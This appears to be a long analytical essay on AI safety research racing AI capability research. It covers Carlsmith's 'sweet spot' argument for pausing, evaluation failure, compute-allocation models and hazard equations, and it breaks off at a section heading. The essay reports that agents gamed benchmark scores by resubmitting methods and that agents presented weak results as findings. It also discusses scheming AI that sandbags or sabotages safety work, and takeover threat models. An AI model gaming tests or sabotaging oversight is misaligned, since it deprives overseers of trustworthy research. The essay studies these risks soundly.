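The model's frontier grows by 20% a month at the start, and this rate gradually falls towards 10% as the constant human contribution matters less, so there is no intelligence explosion. The developer that gets no AI help with safety still runs out of margin in under six months. Evidence against an imminent intelligence explosion therefore doesn't refute Carlsmith's argument, which depends only on a lasting difference between the speeds of the two lines.

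The equations also add human and AI labour together, as if either could replace the other. That is probably their least realistic feature.

### Does more capability mean more labour?

The term $aC$ treats a more capable AI system as simply a larger workforce. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits this into two quantities. Capability, in this narrower sense, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

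Standard growth models measure all research labour on one scale, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He instead models research as many tasks, where extra work on one does little to make up for missing work on another.

Let $L$ be the number of human researchers, $X$ the amount of AI labour measured in researcher-equivalents, and $\alpha$ the share of tasks that AI can do. The parameter $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. If the developer assigns everybody as well as possible, its research output is

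$$Q=\left[\alpha^{1/\sigma}X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

This holds until $\alpha$ reaches $X/(L+X)$. Beyond that point there is too little AI labour to cover all the tasks AI could do, so people do some of them, and output stays at $L+X$.

At $\sigma=0.5$, a little below Tadepalli's main estimate of 0.61, the formula reduces to

$$Q=\frac{1}{\alpha^2/X+(1-\alpha)^2/L}$$

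The following figures use it for a developer with 100 human researchers.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with 900 units of AI labour | Output with 9,000 units |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 360 | 396 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5,263 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 9,100 |

With 900 units of AI labour, an advance from 90% to 99% of tasks does not raise output, because the developer has no additional AI labour to put on the new tasks. When AI can do only half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises output by just 10%, because the half that humans must do limits output. A developer therefore gets the full benefit of greater capability only if its systems can do more tasks and also become cheaper to run, or if it buys more computing power.

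Tadepalli does not treat safety research separately, but the table suggests how it could fall behind capability research. Suppose two teams have equal staff, and AI can do 90% of the tasks in the capability team's work but 50% in the safety team's. If AI became ten times as efficient, the capability team would produce more than five times as much as before, while the safety team would produce 1.1 times as much. The ratio $b/a$ would then fall solely because AI had become more efficient.

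Tadepalli also uses the model to ask whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating if the number of researchers and computers stayed fixed. This requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double both efficiency and the output that the remaining human tasks would allow if AI labour were unlimited. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07 doublings, which is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year (both in logarithms). The estimate for the second condition, which concerns capability, is 3.45 doublings. Tadepalli derived it from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do all research tasks up to a certain length. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

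Both estimates are above 1, but their 95% intervals extend below it, running from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and the model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. The more robust finding is that the efficiency value was lower than the capability value in 80% of the draws, so a developer that tracks only its systems' new capabilities may be watching the wrong quantity.

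### How much AI speeds up capability research

Nobody has measured $a$ directly. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which published an "R&D Automation Index" in September 2026. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 model development tasks for July from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. Tadepalli says the index weights each category by the staff time spent on it.

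The ratings follow Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without any human). At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that by August Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least AL3 for more than 90%. It had not reached AL5 in anything that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AL5 would require an AI to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and then build, test and deploy the solution alone.

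The index rose quickly, from under 1% to 26% in six months, but it counts tasks that have crossed a threshold and does not measure how fast work gets done. If the 26% now took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. If instead all the work at AL3 or above went twice as fast, they could do about 1.8 times as much. Both assumptions fit the published figures. Claude did the rating, so a tendency to overrate its own contribution could affect all the categories at once.

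Speeding up some tasks also moves the delay to others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic found human code review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. Tadepalli's table shows the same effect, with the tasks that only people can do limiting total output.

Estimates of how staff productivity translates into overall progress differ widely. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to make its staff about ten times more productive than it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which concerns the company's Claude Mythos model, disputes this. Its author interprets Anthropic's estimate as requiring about a 40-fold speed-up of labour and guesses that fivefold would be enough. The author understands a model by the AI Futures Project,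 a forecasting group, to require about eightfold.

If progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed and researchers do work four times as fast, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's figure, 1.6 times on the AI Futures figure and 1.8 times on the Redwood author's guess. The fourfold gain is doubtful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an Anthropic risk report on earlier models, cites research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers from staff surveys of this kind. METR also criticised the report for neglecting the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

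*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of the whole loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. As a rough illustration, suppose that 10% more capability speeds up research by 5%, and that each 5% increase in research speed raises capability by 4%. The loop then has a strength of 0.4, so the original 10% leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, and the total gain levels off at about 17%. With a strength above 1, each round would be larger than the one before.

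The economists' back-of-the-envelope estimate is that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much a gain in capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which is close to what $a$ stands for.

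These doubts about the present are compatible with the possibility that fully automating software research could produce explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years. The simulation starts from a level of automation that Anthropic's index has not recorded.

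### How much AI speeds up safety research

The best evidence that $b$ is above zero comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and trained a small model with it for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests.

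A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70%, for instance, closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability, and kept one test per fault hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

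For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the graphics processors, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea.

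The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods and the humans could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

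In a smaller study, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had already had some alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is a small example of the safety loop, in which an existing system helps to align a somewhat stronger one. However, the study covered only faults that were already known and measurable. If the safety range depends on other faults, progress on these ten may hardly raise it.

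The result also depended on fast tests. Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder faults may appear only when an AI works independently for days. If each test took two days, then in 48 hours five agents would test five methods instead of 150. The researchers worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They did not measure this effect, but it would mean that $b$ is smaller than $a$.

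AI agents do much worse when they have no way to test whether they are succeeding. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the main alignment experiment. They had six days, $3,000 of model usage for each paper, computing power for experiments and full internet access. The papers' human authors then reviewed the agents' results as if they were conference submissions.

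The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had tested reasonable hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents usually added caveats instead of changing the research design. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, had nearly all the same problems.

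Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, the contrast suggests that the usefulness of AI labour depends heavily on whether the task has a reliable score. Capability research includes many such tasks, like making a training run cheaper or raising a benchmark result. Safety research has some too, but looking for unknown faults in a new system is not one of them. Apparent progress can also be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AIs doing research may make errors that people fail to notice.

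This suggests that $b$ is smaller than $a$ for now, but doesn't give a figure for either. Cunningham and colleagues raise a further concern by distinguishing narrow from broad capabilities. AI systems might become much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving at a wider range of work. If safety research depends more on that wider range, the capability loop could speed up more than the safety loop.

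The amount of AI labour that a developer assigns to safety matters, and so does the quality of that labour. Raj reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power in the part of that research that AI drove. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. The company has ratings for 378 categories of work but has published only the totals. If those categories include safety research, separate totals for safety and capability would allow a rough comparison of how far AI has automated each.

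## When AI labour is useful and not yet too dangerous

AI systems that could do years of safety research in a few weeks might also be able to do enormous damage. Whether a developer can use them depends on which ability comes first, and by how much. Carlsmith calls the gap between the two the sweet spot. In it, frontier systems are capable enough to radically improve the security factors, if people can elicit that work, and countermeasures leave those systems no option to disempower humanity.

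The second condition holds, whatever the systems want, when an attempt to take over would have only a trivial chance of success or when the systems are not the kind of agents that could plan one. A system could still do smaller harms, such as quietly spoiling an experiment. Better countermeasures raise the upper limit of the band. If the limit is 60 today and AI labour makes a lot of the world's critical software much harder to break into, the limit might rise to 70. The lower limit can differ from task to task, since AI systems might be able to help negotiators reach agreements before they are much use for alignment research.

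Carlsmith calls the region above the upper limit the "spicy zone". Systems in it could disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. A developer can still use their labour if it knows enough about controlling their motivations, so the safety range can extend beyond the sweet spot. Suppose the upper limit is 60 and the developer can reliably shape the motives of systems up to 75. Its safety range then extends to 75, but between 60 and 75 its safety depends on having got those motives right.

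This vulnerability is worse when the systems have many ways to take power, because their inhibitions must rule out every one of them. It is also worse when success is likely, since even a weak desire for power might then make an attempt seem worthwhile. Carlsmith expects that anyone who builds superintelligent agents will have to enter the spicy zone at some point, because restricting the options of a superhuman strategist takes superhuman monitoring.

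### The case for pausing inside the band

The sweet spot matters for strategy because it suggests when to slow down. The argument has four premises:

1. The band exists.
2. The frontier stays in it long enough for AI systems to do a lot of safety work.
3. People can get that work out of the systems.
4. Restraint is limited, so nobody can hold capability back for as long as they like.

If all four are true, the best time to use restraint is inside the band. An earlier pause mostly gives human researchers more time, and a later one leaves people working with systems that could take over. Carlsmith thinks this is worth bearing in mind but says he has no conclusive argument for it.

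To see how strong the argument could be, suppose the band runs from 40 to 60 and the frontier moves 5 points a month, so the developer crosses the band in four months. Suppose also that safety research is ten times as productive inside the band as before it. A six-month pause inside the band then produces as much safety research as 60 months of earlier work. A six-month early pause is therefore worth more than the later one only if it is more than ten times as likely to happen. If the early pause has a 30% chance of happening, the later one needs only a 3% chance to be worth as much.

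The factor of ten assumes that the sixtieth month of work is as useful as the first. If the benefit instead grows with the logarithm of total safety work, and the developer would have done 100 months' worth without a pause, the later pause is worth about eight times as much as the early one.

Extra danger inside the band makes a bigger difference. Suppose each month's worth of work at the earlier rate removes 0.1 percentage points of catastrophe risk. The early pause then removes 0.6 points, while the later one removes 6 points minus the chance of a catastrophe during the six extra months in the band.

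| Hazard per month during the later pause | Net reduction in risk from the later pause | Minimum likelihood of the later pause, relative to the early one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 6.0 points | 10% |
| 0.25% | 4.5 points | 13% |
| 0.5% | 3.0 points | 20% |
| 0.75% | 1.6 points | 38% |
| 1% | 0.1 points | Early pause always better |

By definition, the takeover hazard should be tiny inside the band. But a developer can only estimate where the band is, and Carlsmith mentions the worry that people may be unable to tell when they are in it. Suppose the developer aims for the middle, at 50, and its position relative to the band has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. It has a 16% chance of being above the upper limit. If the hazard there is 3% a month, the average hazard is about 0.5% a month, which doubles the minimum likelihood to 20%. The developer also has a 16% chance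 of being below the lower limit, where its systems are not yet much help.

### Whether the band exists

According to the objection that Carlsmith calls *dangerous rogue options*, the first premise is false because AI systems with enough ability and access to help significantly with safety could also disempower humanity. The upper limit would then coincide with the lower one or come before it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold a view of this kind. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI able to solve a deep problem that defeats the best human researchers "needs to be smart enough to be dangerous". This is most convincing if alignment depends on an insight that no human expert could reach. A system that could supply that insight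 would have to be better than the best humans at a very difficult kind of thinking, and it might well be better at planning a takeover too.

AI systems can help with alignment without solving the whole problem. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith describes a milestone he calls an "alignment MVP" (after "minimum viable product"), which is AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. If humans could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also build an alignment MVP and use it to go faster. They might instead be able to build only the MVP alone, and then need its help to build the superintelligence.

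This shows that the milestone is no harder than the final goal, but an alignment MVP isn't necessarily in the sweet spot. It could be in the spicy zone, where it is safe only because the developer has aligned it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that aligning such a system is already most of the problem. Carlsmith disagrees, because he expects superintelligence to bring many further difficulties.

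He also argues that systems able to cause a loss of control could probably do alignment research as well as top experts, because rogue AIs would eventually have to solve the alignment problem themselves to make sure that their successors shared their goals. If he is right, useful systems come no later than dangerous ones, but the gap between them could still be close to zero. The width of the band then depends on countermeasures and on how much useful work requires less than top-expert research ability. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested could already find training methods for known faults. This is evidence that some useful labour arrives early, though such work is far from radically improving the security factors.

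### How long the band lasts

Even a wide band is of little use if the frontier crosses it in a few weeks. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI is unlikely to stay long near the level of the best human scientists and engineers. It predicts that weak systems will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will be well outside the human range.

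The four-month estimate assumed a constant speed. With the growth equation used earlier for the capability loop, the frontier speeds up from 5 points a month at 40 points to 7 points a month at 60, and the crossing takes about 3.4 months. If automation made this growth ten times as fast, the crossing would take about ten days.

A successful pause would keep the developer in the band for longer, but it has to begin at the right time, and a board that meets once a month could easily miss a ten-day window. The developer can also skip the band altogether, for example if its best system is at 38 and the next training run produces one at 63. The developer can still bring the new system below 60 by limiting its tools and access.

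Carlsmith's first practical concern is that the skills needed for safety work may arrive later than those needed to automate capability research. In the example, if AI systems can speed up capability research at 40 but are no use for alignment until 52, the useful part of the band lasts only 1.6 months. He also worries that there will be too little time even if the skills arrive together, and that developers will not invest enough computing power, money and staff in using them.

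Two other shortages could delay the useful skills. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Automating any task also takes tedious effort, such as building the right software around a model and fixing what goes wrong. A company may prefer to put that effort into its products. Carlsmith admits he has no sophisticated answer to these problems beyond people doing the work and making time for it.

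He is more hopeful about when the skills themselves will arrive. Experiments on AI models resemble capability research, so systems that are good at one should be fairly good at the other. Unlike biology experiments, these run at the speed of computers, and they often use less computing power than capability experiments. This advantage could disappear if researchers had to repeat the most expensive stage of training to find out whether it makes models scheme.

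### Whether people can check the work

To elicit good safety research, a developer has to be able to recognise it. Carlsmith calls the inability to do so *evaluation failure*, and it can happen even with AI systems that have no wish to harm anybody. A system might write what its reviewers want to hear or cheat on a test, or the reviewers may be unable to tell whether the result is any good.

How serious this is depends on the kind of research. In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work, people check whether some measurement has improved. In "normal science", they judge experiments by how well an explanation fits the data and predicts new results, and they check mathematical arguments formally. He thinks humans have a good record at this, and he puts a lot of alignment research in this group. In conceptual research, people have no experiment or proof to settle a question, so they rely on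 thinking and arguing. Examples include identifying new threats and judging whether a safety case is complete. Philosophers and futurists have long worked this way and still disagree about a great deal.

The distinction is about how people evaluate research, not how hard the ideas are to come up with. Carlsmith does not count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual achievement, because astronomers could test its predictions.

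If AI speeds up only the checkable part of safety work, the case for a pause inside the band is weaker. Suppose 80% of the work is checkable and goes ten times as fast, humans do the other 20% at their old speed, and progress requires both. Safety work as a whole then goes only about 3.6 times as fast. A six-month pause equals about 21 months of work at the old speed, instead of 60. To match the expected benefit of an early pause, it has to be at least 28% as likely to happen, before counting any extra danger.

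Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. For instance, researchers could hide recent results in string theory from an AI's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to rediscover them. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people notice them. He is unsure how far such methods will go. A crowd of untrained workers would probably struggle to judge a new paper in string theory, even if AI systems divided it into small questions and debated each one in front of them.

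People can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of research. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing such a story. The second reason doesn't apply to a very capable AI, so researchers would need separate evidence about its motives. They could get some by examining its internal workings. They could also test whether good behaviour on easy tasks carries over to harder tasks they can still check, and use the result to judge how it will behave on tasks they can't.

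*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why the mistakes of well-meaning AI systems could be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

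The researchers also worry about how people combine correct results. Suppose a new model passes five tests, each of which would miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five tests miss the flaw about 0.03% of the time. But if all the tests rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and they all miss the flaw when it is, the chance rises to about 5%, more than 150 times as high. AI agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions.

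Capability researchers have some of the same problems, so companies have a commercial reason to solve them. Carlsmith takes only some comfort from this, because a company can retry a ruined training run, whereas a mistake in a safety case could lead it to deploy a system that takes over. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that companies can ultimately measure capability by things like revenue or chip production, while assessing alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Capability research might therefore be inherently easier to automate.

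### AI systems that undermine safety work

Carlsmith's remaining core objection, *differential sabotage*, is that AI systems seeking power may deliberately do worse safety research than they could. They would have no similar reason to sabotage capability research, which could give them or their successors more power. This would weaken the safety loop but not the capability loop.

Deliberate sabotage is harder to catch than ordinary mistakes. A manager checking an employee's code for accidental bugs can review it much less strictly than one who suspects the employee of trying to ruin the company. A saboteur can plan for the review and hide a fault that appears only months later. An AI system could also hold back its best ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. Reviewers might correctly judge that every paper it writes is sound and still never learn that it could have written better ones.

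Sabotage also affects where the sweet spot ends. A system that couldn't seize power today might plant a flaw in the methods that people will use to align its successor. The system is in the sweet spot only if the countermeasures rule this out too.

Carlsmith describes three ways to get safe research despite this problem. The first is to use early research systems, which may not be schemers. In 2025 he thought existing models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and pointed out that an AI can contribute to a long-term research programme while pursuing only short-term tasks. The second is to detect scheming and train it away, with AI systems helping to develop the methods. The third is to get useful work out of scheming systems by checking everything they produce, defeating any sandbagging and blocking their other dangerous options. He finds this last approach frightening and would use it only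 until trustworthy systems can replace the schemers.

The third way also works much better for experimental research than for conceptual research. Reviewers can rerun an experiment that a suspected schemer reports, but they have little protection against a subtly misleading argument about which dangers matter. Differential sabotage therefore does the most damage to the conceptual work that people already find hardest to evaluate.

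### Early and late restraint

The last premise treats restraint as a limited budget. This is often accurate for a single developer with a lead over its rivals. A developer with a six-month lead can spend six months on safety without falling behind, and a month used early is not available later.

Restraint between countries also seems to have a time limit, though for a different reason. In his 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At this rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, because fewer people would be working on capabilities and they would have less computing power for experiments.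 Carlsmith concludes that a pause of a few years is more feasible than one of several decades, and that the first years would be the most valuable for alignment research anyway.

But restraint may become politically easier with practice. Carlsmith notes that early efforts could teach people to build coalitions, put monitoring systems in place and make stricter policies seem realistic. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of a strategy of racing until AI is nearly too dangerous and promising to slow down at the last moment. The race may be too hard to slow by then, and in the meantime developers who just want to push ahead can use the promise as cover.

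In the example, an early pause's effect on the chance of a later one can matter more than the work done during the early pause, which is six months of research. If the early pause raises the chance of a later 60-month pause from 20% to 30%, it adds six more months of expected work. If it instead causes a backlash that lowers the chance from 20% to 5%, it loses nine months of expected work, more than the six it produced. Advocates of early and late restraint could therefore agree on every figure about the band and still disagree about when to pause, because they have different views about politics.

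The 2026 essay gives another argument for pausing earlier. More capable AI could make biological weapons easier to produce, and defences may not improve fast enough to compensate. In that case, the world would be more dangerous during a later pause.

A late pause also has to keep AI labour running. If regulators shut down the data centres, or cut off access to the best safe systems, the research goes back to human speed and the tenfold advantage disappears. Carlsmith therefore wants rules that set aside enough computing power for automated safety research. (Formal models of when to pause can also let the productivity of research and the danger change continuously, instead of switching at the limits of a band.)

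### Putting human labour first

The strategy has little appeal for people who think humans must make radical progress on alignment before using AI labour. Connor Leahy and colleagues (2024), whom Carlsmith quotes, say that strategies that use AI to align AI step by step contain an "ordering error", because people must achieve alignment before they can use AI systems safely and effectively. In their view, supporters of these strategies never say when anyone does the hard part.

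This rejects the first premise and also rules out using AI labour in the spicy zone, since nobody would know how to give the systems there acceptable motives. Someone who rejects only the first premise could still use AI labour there after making enough progress on motives. Someone who accepts that the band exists but thinks nobody can check the work would rely on humans for a different reason, and might change their mind if evaluation improved.

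Yudkowsky and Soares, the leaders of MIRI, go further and doubt that present-day humans can do the work either. According to *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* (If Anyone Builds It), aligning superintelligence is probably possible in principle but looks far beyond what today's researchers could get right on the first critical try. Smarter humans might manage it, and they would be easier to trust than machines because people share basic motivations and can usually follow one another's reasoning. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for a halt to the development of superintelligence while people work on enhancing human intelligence.

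Their plan needs much more restraint than a pause inside the band. Carlsmith expects that enhancement of biological brains would take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the techniques and use them to enhance people, who would then have to do the alignment research at the speed of biological thought. AI could help develop the techniques, but the research would still depend on a small number of people. The plan therefore conflicts with the premise that restraint is limited, unless its supporters can show that a pause of decades is feasible. They could also accept that such a pause is unlikely and argue that every shorter one ends in disaster.

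Whole brain emulation would avoid the slowness of biology, but Carlsmith thinks reliable human emulations are still far off. He cites an estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so adding many more researchers could make a large difference. AI labour could speed up the work further, but he expects the necessary experiments on real brains to take longer than building good automated alignment researchers.

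He does not rule out that enhanced humans are the only way. Automated research could still be useful in that case, because experiments that show how dangerous AI systems are would give governments a reason to agree to a long pause. But he rejects the claim, which he attributes to some advocates of a ban, that people worried about AI should stop working on technical alignment. That would make sense only if they were highly confident that humanity cannot survive without a ban lasting several decades, and he thinks nobody has grounds for such confidence.

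## A model of one developer dividing its compute

In the pause examples, safety research suddenly became ten times as productive when the frontier entered the sweet spot. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) instead lets danger and research speed change gradually, and adds customers who compete with the researchers for computing power. He asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly danger and to limit how late development runs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same equations to ask who should give up computing power when safety research needs more.

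The two papers are the fullest mathematical version of the one-developer model so far. Both are preprints dated November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts, and says he checked all the output himself.

### The equations

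The developer owns a stock of computing power, or compute, which it divides among capability research, safety research and customers. (The symbols are Gan's own, and some of them had other meanings in earlier sections.)

$$x+s+i=1,\qquad K(t)=e^{Gt}$$

Here $x$ is the share of compute used for capability research, $s$ the share used for safety research and $i$ the share used to serve customers. Total compute $K$ grows at the rate $G$ and doubles every six months, however the developer divides it. A constant 5% share is therefore twice as much compute after six months.

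Capability research moves the frontier $F$ at the speed

$$\dot F=\phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

where the dot means change per month. $F$ runs from 0, when AI can fully automate coding, to 1, when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan calls the time in between the takeoff period. The term $xK$ is the amount of compute in capability research. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, four times as much compute doubles the speed. The function $\phi(F)$ is the research productivity of the developer's current best model, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff period. This is the capability loop in one term. A developer that halves its research share slows to about 71% of full speed at first. It finishes in month 22 instead of month 18, because its growing compute makes up some of the loss.

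Safety research builds a stock of knowledge $S$:

$$\dot S=\sigma(F)\,y(s),\qquad y(s)=\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

The productivity $\sigma$ is the knowledge that a month of safety work adds when safety gets its usual 5% of compute. The multiplier $y(s)$ adjusts this for other shares. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since it comes from watching deployed models. The other half grows with safety compute, but with diminishing returns. If the developer puts all its compute into safety, a twentyfold increase, it learns only 2.74 times as fast.

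Knowledge reduces the monthly hazard $\lambda$ of an irreversible loss of control:

$$\lambda=\bigl[h(F)+k(F)\dot F\bigr]e^{-S}$$

*State hazard* $h(F)$ is the danger per month of having a model of capability $F$ in operation. *Step hazard* $k(F)$ is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The factor $e^{-S}$ scales both down, so adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to $S$ halves all later hazard. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period, which ends at time $T$, gives the probability of catastrophe:

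$$H=\int_0^{T}\lambda\,dt,\qquad P=1-e^{-H}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has to cross a stretch of the scale where the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step hazard totals 0.03. Crossing in two months gives a total hazard of 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, and crossing in six months gives 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. Going slowly is worth it only if what the developer learns in the extra four months lowers the hazard by at least 0.04, on this stretch or later ones.

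These equations let one calculate Carlsmith's safety range. It is the highest $F$ at which the hazard $\lambda$ stays within a given limit, and it rises as the developer adds to $S$. The range also depends on how fast the developer advances, which the two-line picture leaves out. In Gan's scenario, state hazard and step hazard are equal at full speed, so a developer that stops advancing immediately halves its total hazard.

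The baseline is pessimistic about AI labour in one respect. Better models make capability research ten times as fast, but they do not speed up safety research, because $\sigma$ stays constant. Learning also depends on safety's share of compute, so growth in total compute doesn't help. Carlsmith's comparability condition therefore fails by assumption, though some of Gan's variants relax this.

### Where the numbers come from

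Most of the risk figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026. The group lists four ways for the US government to slow frontier development:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company publishes.
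3. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A limit on risk, for example 1% existential risk per company per month, which independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate.

The AI Futures Project thinks the fourth would be best if the government could carry it out well. In its example, the assessors might conclude that full-speed development from automated coding to AI that dominates top experts would take 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The risk limit would reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the average risk would be roughly 1% per company per month. The group gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty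 of alignment.

Gan takes over the 18 months, the 75% and the 40%. To get from the last figure to a value for $\sigma$, he treats the risk limit as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research keeps its usual share and compute does not grow. A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386 and a 40% risk to 0.511. The early model is fairly safe, so waiting for a year adds only 0.018. The knowledge from that year then has to reduce the rest to 0.493:

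$$1.386\,e^{-12\sigma}=0.493\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sigma\approx0.086$$

At this rate, a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Much of what follows depends on this figure, which nobody has measured. It comes from one illustrative guess and from Gan's decision to interpret a system of risk assessment as a pause.

Gan assumes that the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. He also assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability scale. At full speed the developer covers that half in the last three months, so the hazard rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. The danger then stops, because he assumes that a top-expert AI still under human control can help to align its successors.

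### Who gives up the compute

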